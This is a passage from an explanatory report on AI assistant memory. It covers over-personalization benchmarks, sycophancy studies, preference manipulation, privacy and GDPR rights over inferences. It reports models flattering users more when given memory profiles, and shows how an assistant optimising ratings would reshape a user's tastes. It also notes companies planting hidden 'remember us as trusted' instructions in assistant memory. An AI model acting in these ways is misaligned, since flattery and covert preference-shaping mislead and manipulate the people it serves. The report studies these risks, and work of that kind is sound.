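These remedies can work together. When Maya mentions she has signed a lease in Porto, the system looks for entries that depend on where she lives. It updates her home, marks her list of favourite local restaurants as out of date, and asks whether she wants vegetarian suggestions in Porto from now on. It saves her answer alongside the earlier version and does not change the pinned booking rule.

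### Applying a preference in the wrong place

Even a current, accurate entry causes trouble if the assistant applies it where it is irrelevant or unwelcome, which is called over-personalization. If Maya asks for a barbecue menu for her meat-eating colleagues, a page of lentil dishes would be a failure, even though the assistant remembered her diet correctly.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a benchmark called RPEval. Each basic test item pairs a request with a stored preference. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support a more general answer, or let it dominate the answer. For example, a taste for music with a strong beat shouldn't affect a request for something to fall asleep to. The researchers generated 8,255 items with the help of GPT-4.1, then had people check a sample to produce a final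 test set of 953. The table shows how often people and models made the right decision.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though their prompt told them to judge whether each one applied. When there were several preferences at once, people got every decision right for 73% of requests, while the models did so for only 2% to 6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their figures only weakly support this, because the smallest model had the lowest score.

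Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, has a model consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference used. For example, someone who wanted a strong beat would probably not have asked for sleep music. The method combines this with an estimate of how plausible each intention is, given what the assistant knows about the user. On failures from a commercial assistant, it handled 83% of the stored preferences correctly, compared with 55% for a plain prompt and 24% for a prompt that reminded the model to check relevance. Adding such a reminder can therefore make results worse.

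A September study, *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026), suggests why. The researchers tested whether models can identify a preference that doesn't apply, decide not to use it, and follow that decision in their answers. They ran four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on RPEval and another benchmark, BenchPreS. When Gemma 4 31B only had to label preferences, it correctly rejected 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that didn't apply. When it had to write the response, it used them anyway, with an average leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

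The models still had the relevant information, because probes could read from their activations whether a preference applied. The researchers then had each model label the preferences and write its answer in a single response. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers that followed a wrong label outnumbered answers that ignored a right one. The labels had often become less accurate just because the model had to write an answer next. Ministral 3 8B's rejection rate for inapplicable preferences in BenchPreS, for example, fell from 84% to 19%.

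To measure this tendency, Jang and colleagues calculated a score for each decision:

$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress}).$$

Telling Ministral that it would have to write a personalized answer raised its average score on BenchPreS by about 3, enough to take a preference from a score of −2, where the model has a 12% chance of applying it, to +1, where the chance is 73%. Telling the model to write only "Task completed." afterwards had almost no effect. In nearly every case, the models still ranked applicable preferences above inapplicable ones about as well as before, but they had become more likely to apply both kinds.

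Making the decision in a separate call to the model, before any mention of writing an answer, helped a great deal. These are the leakage scores on BenchPreS, where lower is better:

| Model | Answer only | Decide and answer together | Decide separately first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

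The models followed applicable preferences about as well as before, or better. On RPEval, deciding first cut leakage by 3.1 to 4.0 points when the preferences were written out as statements, but by only 0.9 to 1.8 points when the model had to infer them from past conversations. An explicit record may therefore make a preference easier to leave out when it doesn't apply, as well as easier to read. GPT-5.4 did the scoring, and the study didn't include the largest commercial models.

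### When should a companion bring something up?

An AI companion can bring up an accurate, relevant memory at a bad moment. For *Before Bringing It Up* (October 2026), Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had been feeling low two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things. A third preferred that the companion not remember a passing mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". Users disliked being forgotten, so a companion that never mentioned the past would disappoint them too.

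The researchers turned these accounts into a prompt called Reconsider. It has the model check whether a memory is still valid, whether the user has permitted this use, whether it adds anything, whether now is the right time, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks first. The question must not reveal the memory, because "Do you want to talk about your divorce?" would bring up what Maya wanted left alone. The model also can't silently use a memory the user has forbidden, so it couldn't base holiday suggestions on the divorce.

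Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of answers, one written with Reconsider and one without, covering 80 invented scenarios and five models. GPT-6 Pro preferred the Reconsider answer in 36.5% of pairs and the ordinary answer in 21.3%, with the rest tied. Claude Fable 5.1 preferred the Reconsider answer by 50.8% to 28.0%. No users rated the answers, and each judge appeared relatively generous to models from its own company.

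The Reconsider prompt also contained general advice on conversation. When the researchers gave that advice to both sides in a smaller test with two models, Reconsider's lead shrank to 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other. The memory checks may therefore account for only a modest part of the improvement. Reconsider could also make the companion too cautious. When a user said that "that thing" was keeping them awake, the companion asked what they meant, although it had information on two likely causes and could have offered both.

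### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, agree with them too readily or mirror their views. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how sycophancy changes when a model has information about the user. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or a short memory profile written from them, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts.

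The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human raters on about 82% of a sample. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
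|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A short, readable profile had a much larger effect on three models than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Jang and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since their models were also more likely to use preferences when they expected to write a personalized answer. Some models even became more agreeable after reading long conversations unrelated to the user. GPT-5.1's results show that the effect isn't inevitable.

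The political part of the study produced a weaker result. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a participant's past conversations. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference, but explanations matched a participant's views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point, when the model could infer those views very accurately.

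The researchers in this study built the memory profiles themselves because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products, and they tested policy explanations rather than news. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) instead describes the study as a comparison of models with and without memory enabled, and says that the models aligned a news update with the user's politics. The article acknowledges that no study had directly tested how personalization affects news. It also cites a paper in *Science* whose participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again, which makes training an assistant on approval more dangerous.

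### Preferences that an assistant can influence

Most methods for training an assistant on preferences assume that the preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, an action $a_t$ changes the state of the world $s_t$ and may also change the person's state of mind $\theta_t$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, depends on the state of mind used to evaluate it. If no single way of behaving is best from every state of mind, the designer has to choose which state of mind to use.

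Suppose Maya rates a vegetarian dinner at home as 6 and a fish dinner as −4. After three fish dinners, her taste changes and she rates them as 10. Over $n$ dinners, vegetarian suggestions earn $6n$ points, while fish suggestions earn $-12 + 10(n-3)$. Fish comes out ahead from the eleventh dinner on. Over 30 dinners, the totals depend on who gives the ratings:

| Who rates the dinners | 30 vegetarian dinners | 30 fish dinners |
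|---|---|---|
| Maya as she was at the start | 180 | −120 |
| Maya at the time of each dinner | 180 | 258 |
| Maya as she is at the end | 180 | 300 |

An assistant that maximized her satisfaction at each dinner would change her taste, and so would one that maximized her final verdict. Neither would need to intend to manipulate her, because changing her taste earns the highest score. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks over time resemble the second row, and that standard RLHF resembles the third.

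Using only her original ratings would protect Maya here, but it could also hold her to old preferences after she had changed her mind for good reasons. It could even make her unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served the original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

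Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. An assistant that plans only one step ahead can still gain immediately from influencing the user, as clickbait shows. Nobody can observe the preferences Maya would have developed without the assistant, and they might not be good ones. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every possible state of mind. That rules out the weeknight fish suggestions, since Maya would have objected to them in March. In many cases, this objective would leave the assistant unable to do anything.

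The paper's examples are small and invented, so they show that these objectives can fail but not how often real assistants change what people want. The paper also assumes the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. Real designers know less, which makes the problem harder.

Later work hasn't settled whose judgment should count. *HorizonBench* and *STALE* reward a model for tracking the user's current state, regardless of how the user came to change. The backward-looking test in *Constructive Alignment* would catch changes Maya regrets, but it would miss any that the assistant has thoroughly persuaded her to approve of.

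### Would an editable record help?

An editable record can reveal a change if it keeps older entries. If the history shows "vegetarian at home" in March and "enjoys fish on weeknights" in October, Maya can see the change and decide whether she likes it. Without the March entry, she would see only a description that fits her now.

The memory page works best against changes that didn't come from Maya. The Columbia Journalism Review article reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Some of these instructions told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. If one appeared on Maya's memory page, she could recognize that she had never said it and delete it.

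A user's approval of a preference is weaker evidence in its favour if the assistant influenced her to hold it. Carroll and colleagues point out that even regularly relearning someone's preferences may not help, since a person who has been influenced may confirm the new ones. People can also come to accept a profile's description of them, as some did when an AI rated their behaviour at work. In Jain and colleagues' study, three models became more agreeable when they used memory profiles, even though the profiles were plain text that anyone could have read.

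Maya could judge better if the record also covered what the assistant had done. If it read "You now often choose fish, and 12 of my last 15 dinner suggestions were fish," she could see where the habit may have come from, whereas the first half alone would only prompt her to agree. She could also decide in advance which changes she wants to hear about, by pinning a note in March that says, "Tell me if I start eating fish at home." The note would ensure that she noticed the change without forbidding it.

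No history can show what Maya would have wanted without the assistant. A company could estimate this for users in general by randomly giving some of them suggestions that ignore their profiles, then comparing both groups' preferences after several months. If the personalized group moved further towards their original profiles, the assistant probably helped make those profiles true.

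## What privacy risks and legal rights come with each form?

The better a profile fits Maya, the more useful it is to anyone else who gets hold of it. Her memory summary condenses months of chats into a few lines about her diet, job, travel and divorce. A thief who broke into her account, or a relative who knew her password, could read it in ten seconds. If her family shares the account, they can read it without breaking in. Jarin and colleagues point out that when deletion is unreliable, the next user may still be able to retrieve an earlier user's details.

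Other people may have more formal means of access. An employer that pays for the assistant may be able to read what its staff type. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. A lawyer in Maya's divorce might ask for her chats. Connected tools can also pass on facts. For example, Gemini's test emails disclosed details it had remembered.

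Some entries are saved to a profile by accident. Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with an ordinary task. Copilot stored 25% more personal details than in normal conversations, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. Someone who pastes in a friend's email about an operation could end up with the friend's operation recorded in their own profile.

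| Form | What an intruder could learn | What Maya can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved statement | The fact, in plain words | Read it and delete it |
| Memory summary | Many facts at once, along with the system's guesses | Edit it, though it may omit some of what the assistant holds |
| Per-user vector | Little at a glance, but a good deal by testing it | Reset all of it, if the product allows that |
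| Shared model weights | Possibly passages from the training data, with effort | Very little, since nothing in them is hers alone |

### Why "unreadable" doesn't mean "private"

If a system can use Maya's user vector to serve her, someone else can use it to learn about her, even though it is only a list of numbers. The easiest way is to log in as Maya and look at the recommendations. If they are full of articles about life after divorce, a thief could guess that she is divorced or separating without interpreting the numbers.

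Someone with both a user's vector and the embedding model can test the vector directly by embedding a phrase and comparing the two. In the Amazon recommender by Li and colleagues, the readable profile stays with the user, and her personal agent sends content providers only a vector that combines her interests. The providers embed their articles with the same model, so they could run this test on her vector with any phrase.

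Take a simplified space with three dimensions, in which "vegetarian cooking" is (1, 0, 0), "life after divorce" is (0, 1, 0) and "motor racing" is (0, 0, 1). If Maya's profile gives cooking a weight of 0.7 and divorce a weight of 0.3, her agent sends

$$p = 0.7\,(1,0,0) + 0.3\,(0,1,0) = (0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0).$$

To test a phrase, the provider multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. It gets 0.3 for divorce and 0 for motor racing, so it can guess that the user has been reading about divorce. Real phrases overlap in meaning, which would make the guess less certain.

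The embedding vector of a short text can reveal its wording. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. A vector that averages a year of behaviour should reveal less, but a store of embedded chats needs the same protection as the chats themselves.

Maya can't find the information about her divorce in the vector to delete it, and the company may not be able to either. That makes it hard to promise that a vector excludes health or ethnicity, since a person's clicks and wording can indicate both.

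### Harm without an outsider

People who share a fact in one setting have expectations about where it will go next. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to mention it at a dinner party. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls respect for those expectations "contextual integrity."

People use the same assistant in many settings, so it can break these expectations without telling anyone else. Suppose Maya mentions her divorce while changing a hotel booking. A month later she asks for help with a salary negotiation, and the assistant suggests asking for shorter hours "given what you've been through". She has received worse advice and an unwelcome reminder, and she may confide less in future.

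The assistant could also use the fact without telling Maya. If it inferred an illness and left jobs abroad out of a list of openings, she wouldn't know anything was missing. Sampson and Bogen warn that companies could set prices based on what they assume a person can pay. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the system that misuses the fact has permission to read it.

### Four ways to hold less, or hold it elsewhere

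Local storage keeps the profile on the user's own device. In the design by Li and colleagues, a new content provider can personalize its recommendations without collecting anyone's click history. This avoids creating a large central store that thieves could attack, but the vector still leaves the device. And if an assistant's language model runs on a company's servers, the assistant has to send any profile entry it uses there in the prompt. Maya would also have to protect and back up the profile herself, and she could lose it if she lost her phone.

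Separate profiles limit how far a fact can spread. If Maya had one profile for work and another for home, the assistant couldn't bring up her divorce in a salary negotiation unless she had mentioned it while using the work profile. But she would have to enter and update her booking rule in both, and she could open the wrong profile by mistake. Separation also does more to prevent awkward answers than to protect her from the company, which may still be able to link the two profiles through her account.

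Data minimisation means keeping only what a purpose requires. To book hotels, an assistant needs "one single room, refundable", not the reason for either condition. This is probably the best general protection, because nobody can steal, leak or misapply a fact that the system never kept. However, a preference stored without its reason is harder to check later. Kay wanted Jane to see the evidence behind each entry, and a system that discards the evidence can't show it to her. As a compromise, the system could store a date and a link to the original chat, so that the explanation disappears when Maya deletes the chat.

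Temporary chats work well when Maya knows in advance that a subject is sensitive. She has to explain her circumstances each time, and later chats can't use anything helpful from the conversation. Temporary chats also don't help when she lets a private remark slip in an ordinary chat. Sampson and Bogen add that providers may keep conversation logs for training or debugging even when they don't use them for personalization, so a provider may still have a record of a "temporary" chat that the assistant doesn't remember.

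### The GDPR's rights, applied to four things

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal aspects, including their health, "personal preferences" and interests, a definition that closely fits most user models.

A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and the choice affects what Maya can do. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If it relies on its legitimate interests, hers must not outweigh them, and under Article 21 she can object for reasons relating to her situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. If it claims to need the data to perform its contract with her, this general right to object doesn't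 apply. She can always stop the use of her data for direct marketing, including any profiling for it.

The volunteers in Dash and colleagues' audit used Article 15 to obtain their ChatGPT files. It also lets users learn why a company uses their data and who has received it. Article 16 (reproduced in The DPO Centre's *Article 16*) lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it, they have withdrawn their consent, or the company used it unlawfully. Exceptions include data needed for a legal claim. The company normally has a month to respond.

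| What the company holds | Access | Rectification | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved statement: "Is vegetarian" | A copy in words | Add "eats fish when travelling" | Delete the entry and any copies |
| Inferred trait: "Is pescatarian" | A copy, even if the memory page omits it | Correct it if it states a fact; harder if it records a probability | Delete it, and stop the system from inferring it again |
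| Per-user vector | The numbers, which would tell her little without an explanation | No entry to correct, so the company would have to adjust or rebuild the vector | Reset it and exclude the old chats |
| Shared model weights | Disputed, because the weights may not count as personal data | Possibly only by retraining | Retraining, unlearning, or a filter that hides the output but leaves the weights unchanged |

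The vector row involves some interpretation. A vector linked to Maya's account almost certainly relates to her, so it should count as personal data. But the GDPR doesn't specify how a company should make 500 learned numbers intelligible, and a list of them would hardly meet its requirement for clear and plain language. A useful reply would describe what the vector does, for example that it makes the assistant's answers to her shorter.

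Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

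### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 prohibits using some kinds of data unless an exception applies. These include data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to suit an assistant. Maya's divorce isn't on the list, although most people would consider it private.

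The word "revealing" can extend the stricter rules to data from which sensitive information can be inferred. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied to the name. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. If an assistant inferred an illness from someone's low-salt recipes, its provider would therefore have trouble arguing that the rules don't apply because the person never mentioned an illness or doesn't have one.

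It is still hard to decide which entries count as sensitive. "Vegetarian" usually reveals nothing on the list, but "eats only halal meat" strongly suggests a religion. If every entry that could support a sensitive guess counted as sensitive, an assistant would need explicit consent to remember even ordinary details, such as a recipe.

### Can a prediction be inaccurate?

If Maya's profile lists her as pescatarian and she isn't, she can have it corrected. An estimate that she has a 70% chance of choosing fish tonight is harder to dispute, because it could still be sound if she orders lentils. If the system gave the same estimate for 100 people and 70 of them chose fish, its estimates were good, even though 30 people ordered something else.

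The GDPR requires data to be accurate "having regard to the purposes" for which a company uses them. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice applied this idea to an accountancy exam. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers, because they accurately recorded what he knew on the day. The data would have been inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

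The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly says in its guidance that an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it, but the record should make clear that it is an opinion. For AI systems, this means labelling a prediction as a statistically informed guess.

Maya could still object in several ways. She could show that the restaurant receipt used for the estimate belonged to a friend. She could also ask the company to label "pescatarian" as an inference instead of a fact, or to add her own statement beside it. These options would help little if the estimate used correct data and was properly labeled but still led to suggestions she didn't want.

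In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data-protection law gives people more control over the data that go into a system than over the conclusions drawn from them. They propose a right that would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify the kind of data it uses, explain why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and show that its data and methods are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

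Under this test, Maya could argue that three fish dinners on one trip are a poor basis for a claim about her diet, without having to prove that the 70% estimate was false. A dinner suggestion probably isn't important enough to qualify, but an inference about her health that affected her insurance would be. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable, because a statistically reliable inference can still be unacceptable, and companies, regulators and users would disagree about which inferences are acceptable. The proposal has influenced debate, but the GDPR contains no such right.

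### When the system makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This can include a refusal of credit, but not a restaurant suggestion. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

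A company can fall under this rule without making the final decision. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores, and lenders decided whether to accept customers. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, if an assistant's provider sold a guess about Maya's income to a lender that relied heavily on it, producing that guess might also be an automated decision. No ruling has yet applied this reasoning to an assistant's user model.

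In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court ruled in 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how.

The company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm isn't enough. In the earlier restaurant example, "B ranks first unless you cut the vegetarian weight below 0.3" would be a useful explanation, while a page of embedding vectors would not. If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't exempt all trade secrets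 from access.

This ruling is the closest thing in EU law to a right to a faithful explanation, because it concerns the procedure the company actually used. But it interprets a duty that applies to automated decisions under Article 22. Most personalization falls outside that article, so Maya can't use the ruling to demand an explanation of every odd dinner suggestion.

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists Article 22 as repealed in the UK and replaced by Articles 22A to 22D. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), companies may now generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special-category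 data.

### False statements about real people

The Austrian campaign group noyb has used the accuracy rule in complaints about ChatGPT. In 2024, it complained that the chatbot gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could block the answer but not correct it. In 2025, it filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children and included true details about his family and home town in the story.

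These cases concern what a model produces about someone, rather than what it remembers about its user. Maya could still face the same problem, because a filter that blocks a false statement doesn't remove its cause. In 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded that warning users about possible errors isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, and that companies can't excuse a breach by claiming that compliance is technically impossible.

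Draft ICO guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues warns that correction or erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting the model. Companies therefore have a strong legal reason, as well as a practical one, to store personal facts separately from the shared weights.

### California counts inferences by name

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences to people who ask what it knows about them, including inferences it generated itself. The business can't withhold the profile just because the algorithm that produced it is secret, though it doesn't have to reveal the algorithm.

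The other rights cover inferences unevenly. People can ask a business to correct inaccurate information it maintains about them, which can include inferences. The right to deletion covers information the business collected from them, so it may not cover a trait the business inferred. Maya could have her fish receipts deleted, but not necessarily the inference that she is pescatarian.

Since 2025, California's privacy law has made clear that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. Californians therefore have a stronger argument than Europeans that their law covers the numbers a system learns about them, but those numbers are no easier to correct. From January 2027, businesses must also comply with the state's rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

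### What the EU may change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The amendments are not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, after which the institutions will negotiate.

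*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article that would let companies rely on legitimate interests when using personal data to develop or operate AI. Many already do so, but the legality is disputed. People would keep the right to object. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

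noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding. Cornelißen reads it differently, because the article refers to the existing legitimate-interests rule, which requires companies to weigh their interests against the person's. That seems the more natural reading. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already apply, so the new text would add little protection in return for a clearer permission.

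Another change could affect systems like the one by Li and colleagues. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. But under a new article on pseudonymised data, in which names and other direct identifiers are replaced, a recipient that can't identify the person wouldn't be handling personal data. A content provider that received Maya's vector without her name might then have no duties to her under the GDPR, even though it could infer that she had been reading about divorce. The data would become personal again if the provider passed it to someone who could identify her.

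The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. Depending on the final wording, this could obstruct audits that rely on donated data.

The text has already changed a good deal. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) criticized a May draft that had removed the article on AI and legitimate interests. The article was back by October. The May draft also excluded anything collected through users' prompts from the exception for incidental sensitive data. Whether that exclusion survives may matter more to people who confide in an assistant than the dispute over training data from the web.

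### From notice to a remedy

The table shows what Maya would need at each stage to contest "pescatarian", and how far the GDPR would take her today.

| Stage | What Maya would need | What the GDPR provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that the assistant draws conclusions about her | Information about purposes, rights and qualifying automated decisions | A duty to announce each inference |
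| Access | The belief and everyone who received it | A copy of her data, with its recipients | An easy way to detect omissions or understand a vector |
| Reasons | The Lisbon chat and how the system used it | An explanation of qualifying automated decisions | The same explanation for everyday personalization |
| Dispute | A way to object, and a pause while the company checks | Rectification, objection, and restricted use while accuracy is in question | A clear test for predictions |
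| Change | Different answers, and corrected copies elsewhere | Correction or erasure, with notice to recipients where feasible | A standard test that the answers have changed |
| Review | A person with the power to overrule the system | Human intervention in some automated decisions | Review of smaller decisions that add up |
| Remedy | An order to fix the problem, and compensation for harm | A complaint to a regulator, a court case and damages | A cheap way to prove a small or gradual harm |

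Closing some of these gaps takes less new law than it appears to. Article 5 already requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the accuracy principle. The company can test a correction far more easily than Maya can, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to show that the correction reached the background process, the search index and any learned vector, and that the old belief hadn't come back a month later.

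If the company refuses, she can both complain to a regulator and go to court. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Case C-132/21* (2023) that people may use the two routes at the same time and independently. To get compensation, she must show that the breach caused actual damage, though it needn't be financial or serious. If a wrong entry led the assistant to lose her a €200 hotel deposit, she could prove the loss with a receipt. Harm from a year of slightly worse suggestions would be much harder to prove, and few people would go to court over it.
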